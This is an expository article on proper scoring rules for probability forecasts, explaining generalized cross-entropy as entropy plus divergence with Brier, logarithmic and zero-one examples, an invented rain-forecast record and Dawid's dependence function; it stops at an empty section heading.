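# Generalized cross-entropy: reading a proper scoring loss as entropy plus divergence

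## Probability forecasts, scoring losses and a 100-day example

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. It assigns a number based on the probabilities a forecaster gave to the possible outcomes and the outcome that happened. A rule is proper if forecasters expect their best grade when they state the probabilities they believe. Generalized cross-entropy is the grade a person expects a forecast to get, given their own probabilities for the outcomes. For a proper rule, it equals that person's uncertainty about the outcome plus a penalty for the gap between the forecast and their probabilities. Scoring rules began in meteorology. Economists now use them to draw out people's beliefs, and machine-learning researchers use them to train and test classifiers.

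### What to compare a probability with

Suppose a forecaster says the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.8. Seeing whether it rains won't show us whether 0.8 was the right number, because no instrument measures the probability of rain the way a thermometer measures temperature.

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, describe the same difficulty for classifiers, programs that assign cases to classes. A tester can compare a classifier's chosen class with the correct label, but has no correct probabilities to compare with its output probabilities, except in simulations where the tester wrote the random process. Ferrer and Ramos even call the "true distribution of the data" an ill-defined concept. Any model of the data only supplies another set of probabilities.

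A forecast can therefore be compared with either the outcome or another set of probabilities, which Ferrer and Ramos call a reference distribution. Those probabilities may come from a better-informed forecaster or from the recorded cases.

The *prior* is the probability of an outcome before anyone examines the case. It is often the base rate, so if it rains on half the days in a town, the prior for rain is 0.5. The *posterior* is the probability after taking into account the evidence of the case, such as this evening's pressure readings and satellite pictures. A forecast is normally the forecaster's stated posterior. Stating the prior instead is always possible and takes no skill, so the prior is a natural benchmark. Meteorologists call it the climatological forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe it as the typical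 reference for measuring skill.

### Scoring losses and propriety

Let q be the stated probability of rain, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. A *scoring loss* S(q,y) is the penalty for stating q when the outcome is y, so lower is better. The usual term in the literature is "scoring rule", and authors disagree about the sign. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, which reverses their inequalities. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat them as penalties. They remark that rules with this sign should really be called loss functions, but think it is too late to change the custom.

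Now take someone who believes that rain has probability p. Before the outcome is known, that person expects forecast q to cost

H(p,q) = p S(q,1) + (1 − p) S(q,0).

The loss is *proper* if H(p,p) ≤ H(p,q) for every p and q, meaning that no forecast has a lower expected loss than the one that states your belief. It is *strictly proper* if equality holds only when q = p, so every other forecast has a higher expected loss. The definition doesn't require p to be correct. A forecaster with absurd beliefs also minimizes her expected loss by stating them, although she is wrong about what the loss will be.

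It is easy to choose an improper loss by accident. One obvious choice, the distance |q − y| between forecast and outcome, is improper. Someone who believes the probability of rain is 0.6 and forecasts 0.6 expects a loss of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If she forecasts 1 instead, she expects a loss of 0.4. Anyone whose belief is above one half minimizes their expected loss by claiming to be certain of rain. Gneiting and Raftery make the same criticism of the linear score, which rewards a forecast with the probability it gave to what happened. They note that this score is intuitively appealing but encourages forecasters to exaggerate.

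### Three losses for a yes/no event

The *logarithmic loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. If the forecast probability of rain is q, the loss is −ln q if it rains and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.223 on a rainy day and 1.609 on a dry one. If the forecast is 0 and it rains, the loss is infinite.

The *Brier loss* is the squared difference (q − y)². A forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't, and the loss is never more than 1.

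The *zero-one loss* comes from acting on the likelier outcome, with a loss of 0 if that outcome occurs and 1 if it doesn't. Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.51 therefore both have a loss of 0 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't. At q = 0.5 the outcomes are equally likely, and the loss is usually set to one half.

A little calculus shows that the first two are strictly proper. For the Brier loss,

H(p,q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

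and the derivative with respect to q is

−2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p).

The slope is negative while q is below p and positive once q is above it, so the expected loss has a single lowest point, at q = p. For the logarithmic loss,

H(p,q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

with derivative

−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for every q strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign again depends only on q − p, and again the minimum is at q = p and nowhere else. (If p is exactly 0 or 1, the slope never changes sign, and the expected loss is lowest at the matching end of the scale.)

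Differentiating doesn't help with the zero-one loss, which is flat nearly everywhere, but Ferrer and Ramos give a construction that covers it. For any decision with known costs, the user makes the choice with the lowest expected cost under the stated q, and the forecast's loss is the resulting cost. Every loss of this kind is proper, because the choice made under p has the lowest expected cost under p, so the choice made under another q can't have a lower one. The two expected costs are equal whenever p and q lead to the same choice. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a zero-one loss of 0.4 from saying 0.6, 0.51 or 0.99, because all three lead to taking the umbrella. She can't lower her expected loss by misstating her belief, but misstating it doesn't always raise it either, so the zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper.

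Waghmare and Ziegel point out that multiplying a loss by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change which forecast is best. We could therefore use base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones, or double the Brier loss used here, and the best forecast would be the same.

Other differences between the losses matter a good deal, and they show up even in a single case when there are more than two outcomes. In *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), six people forecast a football match that Brazil wins. One gives 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss. Another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. The second forecast has the lower logarithmic loss, 0.60 against 0.69, because that loss depends only on the probability given to the win. The first has a slightly lower Brier loss (here half the sum of the squared errors for the three outcomes), 0.19 against 0.20,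 because the second person put all the remaining probability on the draw. A third person, who was certain of a draw, has a Brier loss of 1.00 and an infinite logarithmic loss.

With a single yes/no event, the losses can't disagree about which of two forecasts is better. If it rains, a higher q is better on the Brier and logarithmic losses and never worse on the zero-one loss. Disagreements appear only in averages over many days.

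### Where the losses came from

People were making probability forecasts before they had a good way to score them. According to Border's 2019–20 lecture notes, *Convexity and incentive design*, W. E. Cooke began attaching rough probabilities to weather forecasts in Western Australia in 1905, and an American critic objected to "the bewildering complication of uncertainties".

The classic statement of the grading problem is Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters who knew the grading formula might "hedge", tailoring their forecasts to the formula instead of the weather. He proposed the squared-error score as a remedy. His original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the one-component form above. Brier tried it on ten actual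 forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, whereas forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42 (0.095 and 0.21 in the one-component form). He advised forecasters with no skill to state the climatological probability every time rather than forecast the most frequent outcome as a certainty.

Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier as the first to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't game. Border notes that Brier is generally credited with the first strictly proper rule, but finds his argument hard to follow, which is a fair complaint. Brier states only that, among forecasters who give the same forecast on every occasion, the one whose forecast matches the observed frequencies scores best.

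The logarithmic loss goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed a method "for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates" in a 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society. In *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), he also noted a connection with information theory. Border credits him with proving that the loss is strictly proper.

The general theory starts with John McCarthy's 1956 paper, which characterized all the strictly proper rules for a finite set of outcomes but gave no proof. Hendrickson and Buehler supplied one in 1971. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described a client paying a weatherman, where the first problem is to choose payments that get the weatherman to reveal "his actual subjective probabilities". He also mentioned that someone named Gleason had found an error affecting the case of two possible weathers, but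 that he himself had lost interest and never understood exactly what was at issue. Rain or no rain is such a case, but the two derivatives above show that the Brier and logarithmic losses are proper without relying on McCarthy's theorem. The word "proper" came later, apparently from Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

### A hundred days of rain forecasts

Brier also looked at a longer series of 85 rain forecasts. The stated probabilities had some relation to how often it rained, but Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. The following record is invented, with rounder numbers, and its forecaster's scale also needs adjusting.

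| Stated probability of rain | Days | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

It rained on 50 of the 100 days, so the base rate is 0.5. The forecaster leaned the right way on 60 days: the 30 rainy days on which she said 0.8 and the 30 dry days on which she said 0.2. On each of those days she had given probability 0.8 to what happened. On the other 40 days she had given it only 0.2. This makes the average losses quick to compute:

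- Brier: (60 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.64) / 100 = (2.4 + 25.6) / 100 = 0.28.
- Logarithmic: (60 × 0.223 + 40 × 1.609) / 100 = 0.778.
- Zero-one: 40 / 100 = 0.40.

Her rival forecasts the base rate, 0.5, every day. The Brier loss is then 0.25 each day and the logarithmic loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693, whether or not it rains. The zero-one loss is one half each day. A user who broke the tie by always carrying an umbrella, or by never carrying one, would have the same average loss, because they would be wrong on 50 days out of 100.

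The rival has one small advantage because it uses the frequency of rain over the 100 days, which nobody knows until they are over. Brier pointed this out for his own example. To remove the advantage, suppose that the town's long-run records also give 0.5. The comparison is otherwise fair because both parties forecast the same 100 days. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations, since some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others.

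| Average loss | Forecaster | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic | 0.778 | 0.693 |
| Zero-one | 0.40 | 0.50 |

On the Brier and logarithmic losses, the forecaster does about 12 percent worse than a rival who uses no weather observations. Her forecasts do carry information about the weather, since it rained on 60 percent of the days when she said 0.8 and on 40 percent of the days when she said 0.2. She does better than the rival on the zero-one loss, where someone who took an umbrella only when she said 0.8 made ten fewer mistakes than someone who followed the rival. All three losses are proper, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether she is worth listening to.

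## Generalized entropy, cross-entropy and divergence

The three loss functions give different assessments of the forecaster because each has its own measure of how uncertain the weather is and of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Both measures come from the losses that result from decisions.

### From a decision to a loss

Suppose someone has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it means a loss of 1 in any weather, and getting wet means a loss of 4.

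| Cost | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 1 | 1 |
| Leave it at home | 4 | 0 |

If she believes that rain has probability q, she expects a cost of 1 with the umbrella and 4q without it, so she takes it when q is above 0.25. In general, let C(a,y) be the cost of action a when the outcome is y, and let a_q be the action with the lowest expected cost for someone who believes q. Once we know the outcome, we know what that action cost, and we can count the cost as the loss of the forecast that led to it:

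S(q,y) = C(a_q,y).

With these costs, a forecast of 0.3 has a loss of 1 whether or not it rains. A forecast of 0.2 has a loss of 4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

Ferrer and Ramos used this construction to cover the zero-one loss. Brümmer (2010), in *Measuring, refining and calibrating speaker and language information extracted from speech*, made it the basis for evaluating programs that recognize speakers and languages from recordings. In one of his examples, a program identifies the language of a recording so that it can be sent to a suitable human agent. The actions (choosing an agent) don't have to match the outcomes (the languages), because there may be more languages than agents, or more agents than languages. Sending the recording to an agent who isn't fluent in the language might have a moderate cost, and sending it to one who can't even tell which language it is might have a higher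 one.

An action can also be a number. In *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) consider guessing an unknown quantity when the loss is the squared error. The best guess is the mean of your distribution for the quantity, and its expected loss is the variance.

With a finite list of actions, many forecasts lead to the same action and therefore have the same loss, so the loss can't be strictly proper. For the Brier and logarithmic losses, the action is to name a probability, which is scored with the loss itself. The best action for someone who believes q is to name q, so the construction gives back the original loss. Every proper loss comes from some decision problem in this way. Conversely, every decision problem with a best action for each belief gives a proper loss.

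When two actions have the same expected loss, a rule is needed to choose between them. At q = 0.25, taking the umbrella and leaving it have the same expected loss, but their actual losses differ once the weather is known. Brümmer adds a fixed tie-breaking rule to each decision problem, while Grünwald and Dawid also allow random choices. The usual zero-one loss of one half for a forecast of 0.5 is the expected loss from tossing a coin to choose between the two actions.

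### Splitting the expected cost in two

Now let a second person judge the forecast. The forecaster said q, and the user acted on it by choosing a_q. The judge believes that rain has probability p, so the loss she expects is H(p,q), the average of S(q,1) and S(q,0) weighted by p and 1 − p. This is the *generalized cross-entropy*. (Machine-learning researchers also use the name for an unrelated loss, meant for training classifiers on data in which some of the labels are wrong.)

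If the judge had made the decision herself, she would have chosen a_p and expected a loss of H(p,p), or H(p) for short. This is the *generalized entropy* of p, the lowest loss that someone who believes p can expect. It measures her uncertainty by the loss it leads her to expect in the decision at hand. In the umbrella example, someone who believes that rain has probability 0.1 leaves the umbrella at home and expects a loss of 0.4.

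By the judge's own probabilities, no action can be better than her best one, which gives the central inequality in one line:

H(p,q) = (expected cost of a_q under p) ≥ (lowest expected cost of any action under p) = H(p).

The excess is the *divergence*, D(p,q) = H(p,q) − H(p). Moving H(p) to the other side gives

H(p,q) = H(p) + D(p,q).

The equation is a definition, and we could write it for any loss. For a proper loss, D is never negative, so we can treat it as a penalty for the gap between q and p. D can be negative for an improper loss such as |q − y|, where the "divergence" of q = 1 from p = 0.6 would be 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08.

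Suppose the judge believes the probability of rain is 0.1 and the forecaster says 0.3. The user takes the umbrella, for a loss of 1. The judge would have left it at home, with an expected loss of 0.4. Her expected loss of 1 is therefore an entropy of 0.4, from her own uncertainty about the weather, plus a divergence of 0.6, from a decision she thinks was wrong. If the forecaster had said 0.2, the user would have left the umbrella at home and the divergence would have been 0, although 0.2 is twice the judge's probability. A divergence of 0 means only that the judge is content with the decision. It guarantees that p = q only if the loss is strictly proper.

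### The three losses

For the logarithmic loss, putting q = p into the expected loss gives

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is the entropy that Claude Shannon introduced in information theory. Subtracting it from H(p,q) leaves

D(p,q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The sum of the two is the ordinary cross-entropy that machine-learning researchers use to train classifiers, and the word "generalized" refers to doing the same with other losses.

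For the Brier loss, multiplying out the squares gives

H(p,q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The entropy is p(1 − p), the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The divergence is the squared difference between the two probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery, like Grünwald and Dawid, use Brier's original two-component score, so their values are twice as large.

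For the zero-one loss, someone who believes p acts on the likelier outcome and is wrong with the smaller of the two probabilities, so H(p) is the smaller of p and 1 − p. If p and q are on the same side of one half, they lead to the same action and the divergence is 0. If they are on opposite sides, someone who acts on q is wrong with the larger probability, and the divergence is the difference between the two probabilities, |2p − 1|, no matter how far q is from one half.

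| Loss | H(p) | D(p,q) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Shannon entropy | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
| Brier | p(1 − p) | (p − q)² |
| Zero-one | smaller of p and 1 − p | 0 on the same side of ½, \|2p − 1\| on opposite sides |

If a judge believes the probability of rain is 0.7 and a forecaster says 0.9, the judge expects the forecaster's Brier loss to be 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 and the logarithmic loss to be 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.765. Under the zero-one loss, both would predict rain, and the judge expects a loss of 0.3 because she thinks that prediction has a 0.3 probability of being wrong.

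| Loss | H(0.7, 0.9) | H(0.7) | D(0.7, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Logarithmic | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |
| Zero-one | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Most of the loss in every row is entropy. The judge expects a Brier loss of 0.21 even from her own forecast, which is the best possible by her own beliefs. The forecaster's overconfidence adds only 0.04.

If the forecaster believes her 0.9, she expects a Brier loss of H(0.9) = 0.09 and will think the judge's estimate of 0.25 is much too high. The difference between these two figures, 0.16, is not the divergence, which compares the forecasts 0.9 and 0.7 using only the judge's probabilities.

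Swapping the judge's and forecaster's probabilities changes the divergence for the logarithmic loss. If the judge believes 0.9 and the forecaster says 0.7, the divergence is 0.116 instead of 0.154. So D isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, and the order of the probabilities matters. The choice of loss also affects which forecasts count as closer to the judge's belief. For a judge who believes 0.7, the forecasts 0.5 and 0.9 have the same Brier divergence, 0.04, because both are 0.2 away. Under the logarithmic loss, 0.5 is closer, with a divergence of 0.082 compared with 0.154 for 0.9.

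Grünwald and Dawid also interpret the logarithmic case in terms of message lengths. A binary code for reporting outcomes uses short codewords for likely outcomes and long ones for unlikely outcomes. Apart from rounding to whole digits, the best codeword for an outcome of probability q has length −log₂ q, which is the logarithmic loss in base 2. The entropy is then the average length the judge expects from a code designed for her own probabilities, and the divergence is the extra length she expects from a code designed for someone else's. If her probability is 0.7 and the other person's is 0.9, the entropy is 0.881 binary digits per day and the divergence is 0.222.

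The entropy of a yes/no event is greatest at p = 0.5 for all three losses, where it is 0.25 for Brier, 0.693 for logarithmic and 0.5 for zero-one. The divergence may have no maximum. For the logarithmic loss, it is infinite if the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0 and the judge gives it any positive probability. Brümmer comments that a decision made in good faith can still have "consequences that are arbitrarily bad".

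### Why entropy is concave

Every generalized entropy is *concave*, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes above the graph.

For a fixed action a, the expected cost p C(a,1) + (1 − p) C(a,0) is a straight line in the judge's probability p. Taking the umbrella gives a flat line at 1, and leaving it gives the line 4p. At each p, the judge chooses the action with the lower expected cost, so H(p) is the smaller of 1 and 4p. It rises to 1 at p = 0.25 and is flat from there on. Each further action adds another line, and H remains concave because it is the minimum of straight lines.

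Waghmare and Ziegel give a proof that uses only propriety. Take two beliefs p and r, and let m = λp + (1 − λ)r be a mixture of them, with λ between 0 and 1. For a fixed forecast m, the expected loss is a straight line in the judge's probability, so

H(m) = λH(p,m) + (1 − λ)H(r,m) ≥ λH(p) + (1 − λ)H(r).

The inequality applies H(p,q) ≥ H(p) twice, once for each belief.

Suppose your probability is 0.7, but you expect to see a satellite picture before you make your forecast. You think the picture is equally likely to move your probability to 0.5 or to 0.9. If you forecast now, your expected Brier loss is H(0.7) = 0.21. If you wait, it is the average of H(0.5) = 0.25 and H(0.9) = 0.09, which is 0.17. The picture might leave you more uncertain, but by your present probabilities, looking at it can't increase your expected loss.

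This property makes H a plausible measure of uncertainty in its own right. According to Grünwald and Dawid, Morris DeGroot in 1962 and C. R. Rao in 1982 proposed concave functions, such as Shannon's entropy, as general measures of the uncertainty or diversity in a distribution.

### From a concave curve back to a loss

The construction also works in reverse, so we can choose any concave entropy we like and find a proper loss that goes with it.

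Draw the graph of H between 0 and 1, and draw the tangent to it at q. If H′(q) is the slope there, the height of the tangent at p is H(q) + H′(q)(p − q). Now define the loss of forecast q by the heights of this tangent at the two ends of the graph:

S(q,1) = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q),

S(q,0) = H(q) − qH′(q).

Someone who believes p expects the average of the two end heights, weighted by p and 1 − p. Since the tangent is straight, this average is just the tangent's height at p:

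H(p,q) = H(q) + H′(q)(p − q).

The tangent drawn at q touches the concave curve H at q and is never below it. Therefore H(p,q) ≥ H(p), with equality when q = p, and the loss is proper. The divergence D(p,q) is the vertical gap at p between this tangent and the curve. Mathematicians call such a gap a *Bregman divergence*, after Lev Bregman, who used it in optimization in 1967. They usually define it for the convex function −H, where the tangent is below the curve and the gap is the same.

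We can check this on the curve p(1 − p), which has slope 1 − 2q at q. The tangent at q has height q(1 − q) + (1 − q)(1 − 2q) = (1 − q)² at p = 1 and q(1 − q) − q(1 − 2q) = q² at p = 0. These heights are the two values of the Brier loss. At q = 0.9 the tangent has slope −0.8, so its height at p = 0.7 is 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.25. The curve's height there is 0.21, so the gap is 0.04, as before.

A less familiar curve gives a less familiar loss. Take H(p) = √(p(1 − p)), whose graph is a semicircle. The same two formulas give

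S(q,1) = ½√((1 − q)/q) and S(q,0) = ½√(q/(1 − q)).

A forecast of 0.9 then has a loss of 0.167 if it rains and 1.5 if it doesn't. Apart from the factor of one half, this is the loss behind boosting, a method of combining many weak classifiers into a strong one.

Every proper loss comes from tangents in this way. If we plot H(p,q) against p for a fixed q, we get a straight line that touches the entropy curve at p = q and never goes below it. The line is therefore a tangent, and its heights at p = 1 and p = 0 are S(q,1) and S(q,0). The loss is strictly proper exactly when the entropy curve has no straight segments. With more than two outcomes, the tangent line becomes a tangent plane, and the loss is the plane's height at the corner where the outcome that happened has probability 1.

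L. J. Savage published this representation in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery note that he called part of it "figurative", and they give a rigorous version for any finite set of outcomes. They also extend it to general outcomes, such as temperatures, in a theorem they describe as more general and considerably simpler than the earlier results of McCarthy and of Hendrickson and Buehler.

The representation limits which divergences a proper loss can have. Savage showed that for a yes/no event, a divergence that doesn't depend on the order of p and q must be a multiple of (p − q)², so the Brier loss is essentially the only symmetric choice. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two popular distances between distributions, Hellinger and total variation, don't correspond to any proper loss. Both belong to the large family of φ-divergences, in which only the Kullback-Leibler divergence corresponds to a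 proper loss.

The losses penalize the same error differently because their entropy curves bend differently. A curve that bends sharply near q soon falls away from its tangent there, while a nearly straight one stays close to it. When p is close to q, D(p,q) is about half the curvature at q times (p − q)². The Brier curve has the same curvature, 2, everywhere. The curvature of Shannon entropy is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at q = 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99. The logarithmic loss therefore penalizes a small error near certainty much more than an equally small one near one half. The zero-one curve is two straight lines that meet at a corner, so the divergence is 0 unless p and q are on opposite sides of the corner.

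### Corners and infinite slopes

For all this to be precise, the entropy must be finite for every belief, meaning that people who forecast what they believe always expect a finite loss. The loss must also be finite unless the forecast gave probability 0 to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery call a loss that meets these conditions *regular*. When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the expected losses must also exist as integrals.

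The logarithmic loss needs the exception. The slope of Shannon entropy grows without limit as q approaches 0, so the tangent at 0 is vertical. Its height is 0 at p = 0 and infinite everywhere else, which matches a loss of 0 on a dry day and an infinite loss on a rainy one. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (Waggoner, 2021) develops the theory of tangents whose slopes can be infinite and uses it to represent proper losses.

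A curve has no single tangent at a corner. The representation still works if we choose any line that touches the curve there and is nowhere below it, but different lines give different losses with the same entropy. The zero-one entropy has a corner at 0.5, where any slope from −1 to 1 works, and choosing a slope amounts to choosing a tie-breaking rule. A slope of −1 corresponds to always breaking the tie by taking the umbrella, which gives a loss of 0 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't. A slope of 1 corresponds to always leaving it at home, and a slope of 0 gives the usual loss of one half in either case. If the curve is smooth, the entropy determines the loss. *Proper Scoring Rules and Bregman Divergences* (Ovcharov, 2015) examines when this remains true for infinitely many outcomes, where many useful entropies aren't differentiable in the standard sense.

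Sources disagree about whether to use the name "Bregman divergence" when the entropy has corners. Gneiting and Raftery say that the zero-one divergence is not a Bregman divergence, because its entropy is neither smooth nor strictly concave. Ovcharov (2018), in *Proper scoring rules and Bregman divergence*, treats the divergences of proper losses and Bregman divergences as a single concept. Under either usage, the zero-one divergence is the gap between the entropy curve and a line that touches it.

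### Where to put the zero

Suppose we add a charge k(y) to the loss that depends on the outcome but not on the forecast, such as a fixed fee on rainy days. The new expected loss is

H(p,q) + p k(1) + (1 − p) k(0).

The extra terms don't contain q, so H(p) increases by the same amount as the cross-entropy and D(p,q) doesn't change. On the graph, this adds the same straight line to the curve and to all its tangents, so the gaps between them stay the same.

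So all the losses in a family share the same divergence, but their entropies can differ. Entropy can also be misleading as a measure of uncertainty. Someone who is certain of rain still has an umbrella entropy of 1, because carrying the umbrella is a loss she can't avoid even with perfect knowledge of the weather.

Brümmer avoids this by requiring that for every outcome, some action has zero cost. In terms of forecasts, a certain and correct forecast must have a loss of zero, so S(1,1) = S(0,0) = 0. The Brier, logarithmic and zero-one losses already meet this condition. To make the umbrella problem meet it, we subtract 1 from both costs in the rain column:

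| Adjusted cost | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | 1 |
| Leave it at home | 3 | 0 |

Taking the umbrella is still best when q is above 0.25. The entropy is now the smaller of 1 − p and 3p, which is 0 at both p = 0 and p = 1. When the judge believes 0.1 and the forecaster says 0.3, the cross-entropy falls from 1 to 0.9 and the entropy from 0.4 to 0.3, so the divergence stays at 0.6.

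The adjustment is possible whenever the losses for each outcome have a lowest value. It doesn't change the ranking of forecasters scored on the same days, because everyone's total falls by the same amount. Brümmer compares the original and adjusted scales to Fahrenheit and Celsius.

With this adjustment, entropy is never negative and is zero when there is no uncertainty. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) reach the same condition from economics in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*. They measure the uncertainty of a belief by how much worse a decision-maker does than someone who knows the outcome, and they find that every concave function that is zero at certainty is a valid measure of this kind. The adjusted umbrella entropy is an example, because we subtracted the loss of someone who knows the weather, which is 1 on rainy days and 0 on dry ones.

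The condition also simplifies the loss itself. Let the judge be certain of rain, so that p = 1. She expects the loss S(q,1), and her entropy is S(1,1), so the split becomes

S(q,1) = S(1,1) + D(1,q).

*Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization* (2017) shows that every proper loss is the sum of a term that depends only on the outcome and the divergence of the forecast from certainty about that outcome. Under Brümmer's condition the first term is zero, so the loss equals the divergence. If it rains after a forecast of 0.8, the Brier loss of 0.04 is the squared difference between 0.8 and 1, and the logarithmic loss of 0.223 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(1, 0.8). The same holds for a dry day, with 0 in place of 1.

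## What Dawid did with generalized entropy

The statistician A. Philip Dawid turned these quantities into a general set of tools for statistics. He set out the theory in a 1998 technical report, *Coherent measures of discrepancy, uncertainty and dependence*. The work probably began earlier, since his list of *Research Reports (1981-2008)* has a report with nearly the same title under 1994. Dawid and Musio (2014) restate the theory's definitions and central theorem in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*. They also derive a *dependence function* from the same loss as the entropy and the divergence, which Dawid calls the discrepancy.

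### The dependence function

Suppose you are about to learn U, which could be a barometer reading, a satellite picture or somebody else's forecast. Your present probability of rain is p, and it will become p_U once you know U. The dependence of the weather X on U is the fall in entropy that you expect:

C(X,U) = H(p) − E[H(p_U)],

where E is the average over the possible values of U. In the earlier example, a picture that would move your probability from 0.7 to either 0.5 or 0.9 lowered your expected Brier loss from 0.21 to 0.17, so the dependence of rain on the picture is 0.04. For the logarithmic loss, C is the *mutual information*, the standard measure in information theory of how much you learn about one variable from another.

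C is never negative, because H is concave. It is zero if X and U are independent, and for a strictly proper loss it is zero only then. With other losses, the dependence can be zero even when U is informative. Suppose the picture would move your probability of rain from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8. The Brier dependence is 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01. The zero-one dependence is 0.3 minus the average of 0.4 and 0.2, which is 0, because you would predict rain whichever picture you saw.

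Mutual information is the same in both directions, but other dependence functions needn't be. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a siren sounds on a fifth of all days, only on rainy days. Under the Brier loss, the dependence of rain on the siren is 0.0625, while the dependence of the siren on rain is 0.04.

We can also let U be a forecast. In the 100-day record, it rained on half the days overall, on 60 percent of the days when the forecaster said 0.8, and on 40 percent of the days when she said 0.2. If we treat these frequencies as probabilities, we get:

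| Loss | Entropy before hearing her | Average entropy after | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Logarithmic | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| Zero-one | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The dependence is positive for all three losses, even though she did worse than the base rate on two of them. The dependence measures what a listener could learn from her by reading 0.8 as 0.6, whereas her average loss is the loss a listener incurs by using 0.8 as stated. She also looks much more useful under the zero-one loss, where listening to her removes a fifth of the entropy, than under the Brier loss, where it removes a twenty-fifth.

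*On the Structure of Information* (2024) gives much the same definition, with information as the reduction in risk under a chosen loss. Its entropy, like Brümmer's, is adjusted to be zero at certainty, but this doesn't change the dependence because the adjustment lowers both terms of C by the same amount.

Dawid applied generalized entropy to the design of experiments. If you can run only one experiment, you choose the U that you expect to reduce entropy the most, and the entropy should come from the decision you will eventually make. Many classical design criteria use only the variances and covariances of the unknown quantities. Dawid and Sebastiani (1999), in *Coherent dispersion criteria for optimal experimental design*, worked out which criteria of this kind come from decision problems, and from which ones. In the simplest case, the decision is a guess with squared-error loss, and the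 entropy is the variance. Variance can therefore summarize a forecaster's uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature for some users, but a user who cares only about frost needs a different entropy.

### Which divergences can come from a loss

Dawid's theorem also requires the difference D(p,q) − D(p,r) to be *affine* in p for any two forecasts q and r. For a yes/no event, this means that its graph against p is a straight line. The difference is affine because both divergences contain the same entropy H(p), which cancels and leaves H(p,q) − H(p,r), an average of differences in loss weighted by p and 1 − p.

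Take q = 0.8 and r = 0.5 under the Brier loss. The difference is

(p − 0.8)² − (p − 0.5)² = 0.39 − 0.6p.

On a dry day, a forecast of 0.8 has a higher loss than a forecast of 0.5, by 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39. On a rainy day its loss is lower by 0.21. These are the ends of the line, at p = 0 and p = 1, so someone who doesn't know p can still estimate the expected difference by averaging the differences in loss over many days. When the forecaster said 0.8 and it rained on 60 percent of the days, the loss for 0.8 was higher by 0.03 on average, so 0.5 did better.

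If we use the ordinary distance |p − q| as a divergence and p is 0.6, the forecast 0.5 is closer than 0.8 by 0.1. The difference |p − 0.8| − |p − 0.5| is flat up to p = 0.5, falls until p = 0.8, and is flat again, so it isn't affine in p. If we score the days with |q − y| anyway, the forecast 0.8 loses 0.3 less than 0.5 when it rains and 0.3 more when it doesn't, so at p = 0.6 its average loss is lower by 0.06, even though it is further from p. No score for a single outcome can match the difference in distance at every p, because the expected value of any such score is a straight line in p.

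The condition explains why most of the divergences that Waghmare and Ziegel list can't come from a proper loss. It even rules out the Kullback-Leibler divergence with its arguments swapped, because the difference then contains ln p.

Dawid also proved a converse, under some technical conditions. If a divergence is never negative, is zero when q = p, and has affine differences, then it comes from a proper loss. For a yes/no event with finite divergences, we can take S(q,1) = D(1,q) and S(q,0) = D(0,q). Because the differences are affine, the expected loss of q exceeds that of p by D(p,q) − D(p,p), which equals D(p,q). This is never negative, so the loss is proper.

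When judging forecasters, the condition means we can use outcomes to tell which of two forecasts is closer to an unknown p, but we can't tell how close either one is in the same way, because that would require H(p), which isn't affine.

### Forecasting from a range of probabilities

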